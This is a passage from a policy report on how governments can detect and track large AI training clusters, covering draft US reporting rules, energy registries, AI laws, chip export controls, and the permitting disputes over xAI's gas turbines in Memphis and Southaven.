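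Measurement can also correct exaggerated fears. In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "right behind us". He was lobbying Washington to let NVIDIA sell more chips in China, which gave him a reason to stress its progress. Blablová and Rahman replied with public data showing that more than 90 percent of the 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware, and that China still couldn't make enough chips of its own. The Horinger study supports their view with evidence from a specific site.

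A government that judges its lead in AI by counting clusters could feel much safer than it should. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Evidence that a rival has less compute also doesn't always lead to restraint. The institute used its figures to argue for tighter limits on China's access to foreign computing power, and Chinese leaders could read the same figures as a reason to build faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government is already drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion on AI data centers over five years.

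Public measurement seems more likely to reduce alarm than to increase it, because builders already announce their sites and often overstate them. It would be even more valuable if governments wanted an agreement, since neither side would accept a limit it couldn't check. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one tool for checking and cites the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons and has its own team of image analysts.

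Publishing locations also carries a security risk. Epoch AI marks substations, generators and cooling equipment on its images, and someone planning to damage a data center might find that useful. In *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, Jacobs reports that Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, defended the database by saying insiders already have proprietary data while many other people do not. This is a good argument for public access, but it doesn't address security.

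Much of the information Epoch AI publishes about these sites was already public. Google publishes a directory of its data centers, and the Memphis utility labeled two of the substations for Colossus 1 on a satellite photograph. A hostile government also has its own satellites. Publishing the details helps a small group of attackers more, because they would otherwise have to collect them themselves. Epoch AI could publish only the totals for each site and leave out the marked equipment, but other researchers couldn't then check its counts.

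## What the law requires companies to report

Photographs and permits rarely show who is using a cluster and never show what it is training, so a government that wants to know has to ask the companies involved. Premise 3 is that governments can make companies answer. A legal duty to report usually begins when someone builds a cluster, trains a model, ships chips, or rents computing power to a certain kind of customer. American law now partly covers the last three, but as of December 2026 no published federal rule requires a company to report the computing power of a training cluster in the United States.

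### The cluster rule proposed in 2024

The US government came close to requiring companies to report their large clusters. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of every large cluster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published a draft reporting rule on September 11, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), nine days after Musk announced the launch of Colossus 1.

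Under the draft, a company would have had to notify BIS if it did a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to do so within six months. The same would have applied to acquiring or developing a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second "for AI training, without sparsity", with machines connected by links of more than 300 gigabits per second. Notices would have been due every January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent the company questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover its training plans, who held the weights of its models, how it protected them, and the results of safety tests.

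The speed threshold looks exact, but the draft didn't specify a number format, and an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones:

16-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (0.9895 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 101,000 H100s

8-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s

Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s. Their combined theoretical speed was 1 percent below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and almost twice the threshold in 8-bit. The draft's phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the 8-bit figure, because 8-bit is faster. xAI could have argued that "for AI training" meant the format most developers then used, which was 16-bit.

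Even if that argument had succeeded, xAI would have had to report Colossus 1 by October 15, 2024. Notices had to include plans for the following six months, and xAI was already adding another 100,000 chips.

The rule on links matters more for the future. The executive order covered only machines in a single data center. The draft dropped that condition, so two campuses on Microsoft's fast network could have counted as one cluster. But developers have already trained a model across four regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Sites connected by links that slow would have counted separately, so a company could have trained one model on several clusters that were each too small to report.

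President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. BIS never finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it only as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

By then BIS had already sent a mandatory survey, in January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning very capable models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that major developers and compute providers responded. BIS's authority to require answers came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. Opponents of the order argued that Congress had not meant the act for regulating AI, and a court might have agreed. Unless a court does, a later president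 could order another survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

### What energy regulators collect

Electricity rules are advancing faster than AI rules. Since October 12, 2026, utilities in the PJM grid have had to report their largest single-site customers to a new registry, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The registry records the location and power draw of every site of 50 megawatts or more, and whether it has its own power supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. PJM's territory includes two of the five gigawatt sites, New Carlisle and Prometheus. Such a registry shows that a site exists and how large it is, but not what chips it has or who rents them.

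A July 2026 order from federal energy regulators may lead to a national list of large computing sites. It told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, to make these sites register. National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) gives December 31 as the deadline for revising the rules. NERC's August draft requires a site's owner and its operator to register separately, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). NERC sent a proposal to the regulators in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

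The proposed reliability standard covers sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If the final registration rule is similar, the United States will have a fairly complete list of who owns and runs its largest computing sites. The list would still leave out sites of 24 to 40 megawatts, which are large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

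The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, proposed a much lower threshold on November 27, 2026. Its annual survey would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power, enough for about 690 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 1,400 and notes that the proposal doesn't specify whether responding would be mandatory.

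This survey would have the widest coverage of any American scheme but be the least useful for AI policy. EIA would publish only aggregate figures. The confidentiality law it relies on restricts the answers to statistical purposes, so another agency could not search them for an unreported cluster. The answers would also describe the previous year.

商傳媒 reports that on December 1 Congress passed an affordability and jobs bill that would add computing sites to an existing EIA form. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a pending bill that would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy and water use annually. None of these measures is designed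 to find out what the computers are used for.

### Laws about models

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the three main laws on frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for a big run well in advance, and the Commission expects them, under its guidelines, to estimate the compute before pre-training begins. The Commission may therefore hear of a run before it starts, if the developer plans to offer the model in Europe.

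The notice concerns the model, though, and need not identify the cluster. Developers must also keep technical documentation on the compute, time and energy used in training, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a standard form on which developers report training time in both calendar days and chip-days. Dividing chip-days by calendar days gives the average number of chips, so a run of 9 million H100-days that lasted 90 days used an average of 100,000 H100s. The AI Office could learn the cluster's size this way, but probably not its location, and usually only after the run was over. The form is in the code's chapter on transparency, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

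California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could alert California to a powerful model before its release. The law does not require developers to disclose what hardware they used or what they are building.

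New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The state amended it to follow California's law closely. The act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers, but it adds no provisions about clusters.

None of the three laws reliably informs regulators of a cluster before a developer uses it, and a company that only builds clusters and rents them out may not have to report anything. A threshold based on training compute can still cover developers with smaller sites. A developer with 20,000 H100e would have been well below the speed threshold in the draft cluster rule, but a training run there of more than 10²⁶ operations would make the developer subject to California's law. The draft rule would also have required notice of that run. The state would depend on the developer to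 count its operations honestly, because the site would not be large enough to arouse suspicion.

### Chip shipments and foreign customers

The most detailed American reporting rules apply to chips that go abroad. A new BIS rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Under its main condition, a supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or other places under American arms embargoes (National Law Review, 2026). The same applies to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

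TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 has the same TPP in either of the formats that caused trouble for the draft cluster rule:

16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758 H100s, which agrees with the roughly 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 300 of the GB200 chips in Colossus 2, or just over four racks, would also reach 12 million.

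The threshold is far below frontier scale. At the 35 percent utilization used in the earlier examples, 758 H100s would need about six years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that an abandoned rule from January 2025 allowed exports of more than twice as much without a license. The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies receive, not the size of the site, so a data center with 100,000 chips could rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers without reaching it.

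A company can't avoid the limit by splitting work among several sites, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This test is better than a minimum link speed because it would probably cover sites that train together over slow connections, but it is harder to apply because an outsider can't easily tell whether two sites are sharing a workload.

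The rule requires a chip exporter to obtain information about the customer checks that a foreign data center carries out, including whether any customers belong to restricted companies. If the data center refuses to answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the checks must cover more than the direct customer. For example, a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company can trigger the license requirement.

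A data center can also need BIS's authorization because its customers change, even if its chips haven't moved. For example, a data center that served only Europeans needs authorization if it starts providing more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get a license.

The closest thing to a register of clusters is a reporting duty for some advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These chips now need a license unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. A supplier using this exemption must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use these reports to add up the chips going to each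 American company's sites in those countries.

Epoch AI lists no owner or user for the large data center in Nusajaya, Malaysia. If an American company is behind it, BIS will learn about new shipments from the monthly reports; otherwise, the supplier will need a license. The reports don't cover chips that arrived before November, so BIS would have to combine the new data with older sales records.

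Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not itself subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. The monthly reporting requirement seems safer than the rules on renting because it concerns shipments of hardware.

Malaysia is planning its own reporting requirements. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American high-performance AI chips entering or leaving the country, as Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then check one number against the other. For example, a site that reported 10,000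 H100s but drew 100 megawatts would be using far more power than those chips need, and would have to explain the difference.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defense bill includes a companion version. In early December Congress was still debating chip controls in the defense bill. Tracking would help detect chip smuggling but would not reveal what the chips were computing.

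All of these measures concern chips outside the United States. Two 2024 proposals would have introduced customer checks in the country. The Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models, but did not finalize the rule before Biden left office. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

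### Colossus 1 under each law

None of these laws applied to Colossus 1 while xAI was building it. The table assumes that each was already in force in 2024, with its present or proposed wording.

| Law or proposal | Would it have applied? | What the government would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Draft cluster rule | Yes in 8-bit arithmetic; in 16-bit, once xAI planned to expand | The planned cluster, with its location and computing power to follow; any planned run above 10²⁶ operations |
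| PJM registry | No, Memphis is outside PJM | Nothing |
| NERC registration | Perhaps not until spring 2025, when the grid supply passed 50 MW | Owner and operator |
| EIA survey | Yes, if compulsory | Energy use in 2024, reported in 2025 for statistical purposes only |
| EU AI Act | Only through a model above 10²⁵ operations offered in Europe | The model and its training compute, perhaps before training |
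| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only through a model above 10²⁶ operations | A report on the model at release, and any serious incidents |
| November 2026 export rule | No, the chips stayed in the United States | Nothing |
| Chip Security Act | No, for the same reason | Nothing |
| Malaysia's plan, if Tennessee had adopted it | Yes | Number of chips and power use |

The dates in the draft cluster rule would have suited this case well. A notice due on April 15, 2024 had to include everything planned until October 15. If xAI had settled on the Memphis cluster by then, BIS would have heard of it nine days before the first road appeared on the site. If xAI decided a few days later, the next notice was due on July 15, seven weeks before the launch. (Both dates depend on the 8-bit reading.)

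If SB 53 had been in force, the first report required on a model trained at the site would have come in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. It is unclear whether xAI would have had to publish a safety framework. The company had little revenue of its own in 2024, so the requirement would have depended on whether Musk's other companies counted as its affiliates.

Outsiders have learned more about the Memphis sites from disclosures required by securities law than from those required by any AI law. SpaceX had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public, and the prospectus disclosed how much power each batch of chips at Colossus 2 draws. Its first quarterly reports gave the total for installed chips. But companies make these disclosures for investors, usually after the chips are in place, and a private developer doesn't have to make them.

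The draft cluster rule would also have been the most useful one after Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in 2026. As the owner, SpaceX would still have had to report the cluster, and Anthropic would have had to report any training run there above 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic used the chips only to serve customers, it would have had no training run to report, and BIS could have asked SpaceX what had changed.

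### Whether governments should keep a register

A register of clusters would show a government who uses each cluster and for what, which satellites can't. It would cover a small number of companies, since BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 exceeded its thresholds. Owners would find it hard to lie much about a site's size, because officials could compare their answers with satellite estimates. The main benefit is that officials would learn about clusters routinely, rather than from news stories and companies that choose to talk.

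Cost is a weak objection to reporting at this scale. BIS estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time. At the $94.94 an hour EIA uses for its own survey, the total would be about $475,000 a year, roughly a hundredth of 1 percent of the $5.3 billion Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 had cost in capital at launch. The objection becomes stronger as the threshold falls, because a rule covering data centers down to 1 megawatt would affect around 1,400 respondents, most of them far from the frontier of AI.

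Secrecy is a more serious concern. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should store the data. A single database of cluster locations, training plans and security measures would be a valuable target for foreign spies. The locations are mostly visible from space already, unlike the security measures. A register could leave those measures out, since a government doesn't need them to know who can train a frontier model.

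A survey in Texas provides some evidence of what disclosure companies will accept. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, asked more than 400 data center projects over 250 questions about water, energy and other matters, and said individual answers would stay confidential. About 95 percent responded. When ERCOT later asked for permission to publish individual answers about energy and water use, noise and location, only six projects had agreed by December 3, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). More may agree now that ERCOT will publish the county instead of exact coordinates.

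The contrast suggests that companies would give good answers to a confidential register and very few to a voluntary public one. But the draft cluster rule's confidentiality terms would have barred BIS from publishing what it learned unless the president decided that secrecy harmed national defense. Residents and independent researchers would still have had to rely on photographs and permits, and could not have checked whether officials were using the reports.

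The hardest problem is where to set the threshold. BIS proposed 10²⁰ operations a second, which is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision. That was half the size of the largest known cluster at the time, and is now about 3 percent of Colossus 2. A site using the chips at Colossus 2 could reach the threshold with roughly 43 megawatts of IT power, compared with 73 megawatts for H100s. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies every year, including many whose capabilities are no longer unusual.

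Raising the threshold in step with the largest cluster creates the opposite problem, because it exempts clusters that can still do very large training runs. If BIS had multiplied the threshold by 3.3 each year, the rate at which Epoch AI found the largest cluster has grown, it would now be about 740,000 H100e. Colossus 1 would no longer have to be reported, although it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in six days. A government that wants the register to show who might build the most capable model can let the threshold rise, but one that fears a particular level of capability can't, because that capability doesn't become safer when somebody else builds a larger cluster.

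Regulators could reduce the problem by using both kinds of threshold. Companies would file a short annual notice for every cluster above a fixed size, listing its owner, main users, chips and power. They would answer detailed questions about training plans every quarter only for the few clusters near the current record. Measuring size in TPP would avoid the dispute over number formats. Adding up linked sites, as the export rule does, would make it harder for companies to avoid the thresholds by splitting a cluster.

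A company could still run a small cluster without reporting it, or train through a foreign company outside the government's reach, so a register would not prove that no other clusters exist. It would still be worth having, because the companies that now build the largest clusters are well known, mostly American, and have already answered the government's questions once.

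## Whether governments learn of a new cluster in time to act

Premise 4 is that governments learn about a cluster early enough to act. This depends on warning time, the period between the first sign that outsiders can detect and the first large training run. Companies rarely announce when a large run starts, so the estimates here count to the date the site first operated, and the real warning time can be longer. At Colossus 1, xAI did not report single jobs on more than 150,000 chips until five months after the launch.

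### Three kinds of build

| Kind of build | Example | First sign | First operation | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare land | New Carlisle | Land clearing, Feb 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 | 16 months |
| | Stargate Abilene | Land clearing, May 31, 2024 | Sept 26, 2025 | 16 months |
| Existing building | Colossus 2 | Announcement, Mar 7, 2025 | Oct 19, 2025 | 7 months |
| | Colossus 1 | Announcement, June 5, 2024 | Sept 2, 2024 | 3 months |
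| New chips in a working site | Colossus 2, 2026 expansion | More turbines, March 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | About 3 months |
| | Newer chips in place of old ones | Perhaps none | Varies | Perhaps none |

Building on bare land gives the most warning because satellites can observe the builder clearing the site, pouring foundations and putting up a frame and roof. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely 2026) gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time for the shell alone. Cleared land could become almost anything, but a government that noticed it would have more than a year to find out what. SpaceX, the fastest builder, may soon give much less warning. It intends to put up its Gun Range building in Mississippi in four months from bare ground, and if it succeeds, the site will give about as much warning as Colossus 1 did.

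A company that converts an existing building skips the stages outsiders can see most easily. Satellites recorded a new road at Colossus 1 six weeks before the public announcement, but a road beside an old factory would have alerted nobody. The announcement gave only 89 days' warning. Musk said in July 2024 that training had already begun, according to CNBC's *Elon Musk's xAI accused of worsening Memphis smog with unauthorized gas turbines*. If he meant a small run on the first racks, that run started within eight weeks of the announcement.

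A working site already has power, cooling and a building, so its owner can add compute by replacing the chips. Replacing H100s with the first chips used at Colossus 2 could add about 70 percent to a site's compute without increasing its electricity use, and outsiders might see only delivery trucks. Larger expansions leave more evidence, but it is often vague. In March 2026 xAI applied for a permit for a four-story, $659 million building in the Memphis area. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed the building's use at the time. Later that year the company's prospectus disclosed plans for at least 220,000 more chips at Colossus 2.

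### The turbines in Memphis

The gas turbines at Colossus 1 are the best test of how officials respond to a warning, because the county knew about them before the cluster opened.

Local officials negotiated privately with xAI for months before the announcement, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, the legal group that has led the opposition. Residents then noticed turbines on the site. On August 1, 2024, the center asked the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, for any permits it had granted there. The department found none. On August 10, the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that the department had confirmed the turbines had no air permit.

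On August 26, a week before the launch, a Memphis coalition of community and environmental groups (2024) asked the department to investigate. In its letter, which it also sent to a regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the coalition reported at least 18 turbines.

xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, about six months after it had started running them. (The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but this is hard to square with the department's empty file and the date of the application.) In April the law center released aerial photographs, taken at the end of March, that showed 35 turbines. The mayor replied that only 15 of them were running. Thermal images from April 24 showed heat from more than 30.

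Hundreds of people attended a hearing the next day, and every speaker opposed the permit. The department approved it on July 2, 2025, about a year after Musk said training had begun. According to the Tri-State Defender, the permit required equipment to cut nitrogen oxides, and the department said xAI had met the applicable environmental rules. Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) reported that a satellite image from July 1 showed at least 24 turbines still on the site. xAI later removed the turbines the permit did not cover.

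The three parties read the law differently:

- **The health department** relied on a federal exemption for "nonroad engines", a category usually associated with construction equipment, according to the NAACP, the civil rights organization that appealed the permit. Officials said that the exemption let turbines run for up to 364 days. They also told the law center that the temporary turbines had no bearing on the application for 15 permanent ones, the Memphis Flyer reported.
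- **xAI** described the extra generation as temporary. It also cited the department's finding that the project would not push air pollution above national limits.
- **The law center** argued that the exemption doesn't cover turbines at all, and that xAI had exceeded 364 days anyway by June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, it added that 35 turbines together needed a "major source" permit, the kind the law requires for large polluters.

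No court settled the question for Memphis. The local air pollution board heard the appeal for seven hours in December 2025 and dismissed it as moot. A month later, the EPA stated in a rule that even temporary turbines need permits if their emissions are high enough, which supports the law center's position. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the same rule created lighter requirements for some turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. Another firm, Clark Hill, points out that the EPA also raised the possibility of treating turbines as nonroad engines in the future.

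Requiring an air permit for the turbines could have delayed Colossus 1 considerably. The city's utility told CNBC that it was supplying 50 megawatts from the beginning of August 2024. That was between a quarter and a third of what the first 100,000 chips and their cooling needed, so without turbines xAI could not have run most of the chips until the new substation opened the following spring. The county had enough warning to hold up the cluster this way, but it didn't because it had decided that the law didn't require a permit.

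### The turbines in Southaven

Two weeks after Memphis issued its permit, an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. That month Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood the turbines there would be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer.

According to the complaint the NAACP (2026) later filed, the company installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025. State officials had about three months' warning before Colossus 2 started operating on October 19. Residents had no warning. The law center says the first public sign of the turbines came in November, when neighbors complained about the noise.

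Outsiders then struggled to keep count of the turbines. xAI acknowledged 27 unpermitted turbines as of January 2026. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported 59, citing emails between the company's consultants and the state obtained through a public records request. By the end of that month there were 69.

The state quickly approved the permanent power plant. xAI applied on January 14, 2026 to install 41 turbines, and the state issued the permit 55 days later, three weeks after the only public hearing. The permit board upheld the permit at a further hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

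The EPA's statement in January had little immediate effect on the temporary turbines. Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* describes images of more than a dozen still running nearly two weeks later, and the EPA left the matter to local authorities. In April the NAACP sued in federal court under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. In June xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the turbines were "mobile sources" and that losing power abruptly would largely stop its chatbot, Grok, from working (MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026) summarizes the motion).

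Judge Debra Brown refused on October 30 to dismiss the NAACP's suit over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she found the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She also rejected xAI's arguments that the plaintiffs had no standing and that such citizen suits are unconstitutional. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and by the end of October she had not ruled on the NAACP's May request to shut the turbines down.

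Mississippi's regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. The regulator had already let some turbines run for five months beyond their 12-month limit, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The company has agreed with the state to remove all 69 turbines, by July 2027 according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 556,000 H100e in early April, just before the NAACP sued, to 1,475,000 H100e at the beginning of December.

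Even the state officials responsible for approving construction learned of part of the expansion late. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that regulators learned at a meeting in July 2026 that the company was already building on land for which it was still seeking permits. One of the two sites was for a $20 billion data center, where work had apparently begun around the start of the year, about six months before the meeting.

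The state can fine the company up to $25,000 a day for each violation, and SpaceX told investors that the total might reach $6.1 million. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much in rent for Colossus 1 every three and a half hours. The NAACP's lawsuit seeks $124,426 a day, which equals about four minutes of that rent. Fines this small are unlikely to slow a company that wants to build quickly, so officials would need to stop the work or cut off the power.

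### Six gigawatts in Cochise County

Governments have had far more notice of SpaceX's next large proposal. On October 30, 2026, Cochise County, in southeastern Arizona, received an application for a 747-acre data center near a dry lake bed called the Willcox Playa. Musk has since named it Colossus 3. It would cost $50 billion and draw up to 6 gigawatts. If the 6 gigawatts includes cooling, the site could hold about 5 million H100e using the same kinds of chips as Colossus 2, more than three times as much as Colossus 2 holds.

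The applicant's name, Tombstone Resources LLC, revealed little. An AI lobbyist from Houston set up the Wyoming company this year, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*. Some close neighbors received a letter from it in mid-October. Dozens of other residents told a reporter they had learned of the plan less than a week before SpaceX presented it on November 4, according to The Arizona Republic's *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona*.

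At a meeting, SpaceX employees told residents that the first phase would start next spring, about five months later, if the company got its approvals. If that phase then took seven or eight months, as Colossus 2 did, the public would have had about a year's warning.

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the county on November 19 to postpone its decision until the state could confirm it was ready for a site that might use nearly 20 percent of the state's power. KJZZ's *Cochise County supervisors reject AG Mayes' request to delay SpaceX data center* (2026) reports that the three county supervisors refused, arguing that she would force SpaceX to pay for state and federal studies before it had local approval and that an unwarranted delay would harm working people. Residents were also divided at a meeting Mayes held on December 3, where one speaker who lives less than two miles from the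 site worried about noise and heat and another wanted jobs closer than Tucson, according to KJZZ's *Dozens pack into Cochise County town hall event* (2026).

The county's planning staff have recommended approval, with conditions on matters such as electricity, water, fire protection and wildlife. The Arizona Daily Star's *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* reports that opponents submitted nearly 2,700 pages of comments and supporters submitted 216. The planning and zoning commission is due to vote on December 9.

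The site's source of electricity is still unclear. KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026) reports that the site would rely on gas turbines until the local utility could supply it. SpaceX has told the state's utility regulator that it would not build a gas-fired power plant. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) found no confirmation from SpaceX that it would use turbines in Arizona. KJZZ's report and SpaceX's statement could both be true if the company brought in turbines on trailers and did not call them a power plant. Given what happened in Southaven, the county would do well to settle this before it votes.

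### How far the largest site grows during a delay

A government that wants to respond with a new rule has to write it first. If the largest site doubles in compute every seven months, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ 7)

If the computing power of the largest site doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold during a one-year rulemaking and about 11-fold during a two-year one. If the largest site had 1.5 million H100e when officials began a two-year rulemaking, the largest would have about 16 million by the time they finished.

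The numbers are much less certain than the formula makes them look. Epoch AI's range for annual growth was 2.3 to 5.1 times, or 5 to 26 times over two years. Growth also comes in jumps when large buildings open, so there could be almost none in a particular year. But even the low end would be hard for a regulator to keep up with. The US spent 15 months on a cluster rule without finalizing it. If the largest site doubles every seven months, it grows more than fourfold in that time.

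The delay does less damage when the law already exists. The Commerce Department sent its compulsory survey to AI developers within about three months of the executive order because it could use an old statute. Under the draft rule, companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Three months of warning, as at Colossus 1, is enough time to ask such questions and read the answers, but far too little to write the rule that authorizes them. A government that waits for an alarming cluster before legislating will therefore probably be too late to act on that cluster, and perhaps on the next one.

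### Following orders instead of buildings

Companies have usually raised money, reserved chips and arranged for power well before anyone clears land, so a government that tracked these steps would get more notice than one that watched for construction.

Power equipment offers the earliest warning of a new cluster. Lovely reports that developers wait four years on average between requesting a grid connection and receiving power, and that large transformers take two to four years to arrive. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that some large gas turbines take more than five years. A register of these orders could, in principle, give years of warning about a gigawatt site.

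Requests for grid power also produce many false alarms. By April 2026, large customers in Texas had requested about 410 gigawatts, roughly five times what the state's grid can generate, so most of those projects will never be built as proposed. Chip orders come later but are better evidence, because few companies would pay billions of dollars for chips they had nowhere to install. Epoch AI assumes that chips typically go into service about three months after their sale, so officials would need to know about orders as well as deliveries.

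Colossus 1 shows how a fast builder can get around these signs. xAI rented turbines, took over a factory that already had a substation, and got some chips that NVIDIA had reserved for Tesla. Officials watching for a new turbine order or a long wait for grid power would have missed it, but they might have noticed xAI's fundraising. Shortly before the announcement, xAI said it had raised $6 billion, slightly more than Epoch AI's $5.3 billion estimate of the capital cost of the first 100,000 chips. SpaceX may now be even harder to track, since Tom's Hardware suggests that equipment from Tesla could let it bypass suppliers' lead times.

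Tracking orders would still help, especially with slower builders, who make up most of the industry. It would work best if chip sellers had to report each large order, the buyer and the intended site. The buyer could change the site later, but the government would know that the buyer was about to have the chips.

### The case for building fast

The American government has treated fast construction as a national aim. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), which the Department of Justice filed in June to try to end the NAACP's Southaven lawsuit, gives the government's reasons. President Trump had made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and had called expanding energy infrastructure an urgent priority for national and economic security. The department argued that the lawsuit threatened both.

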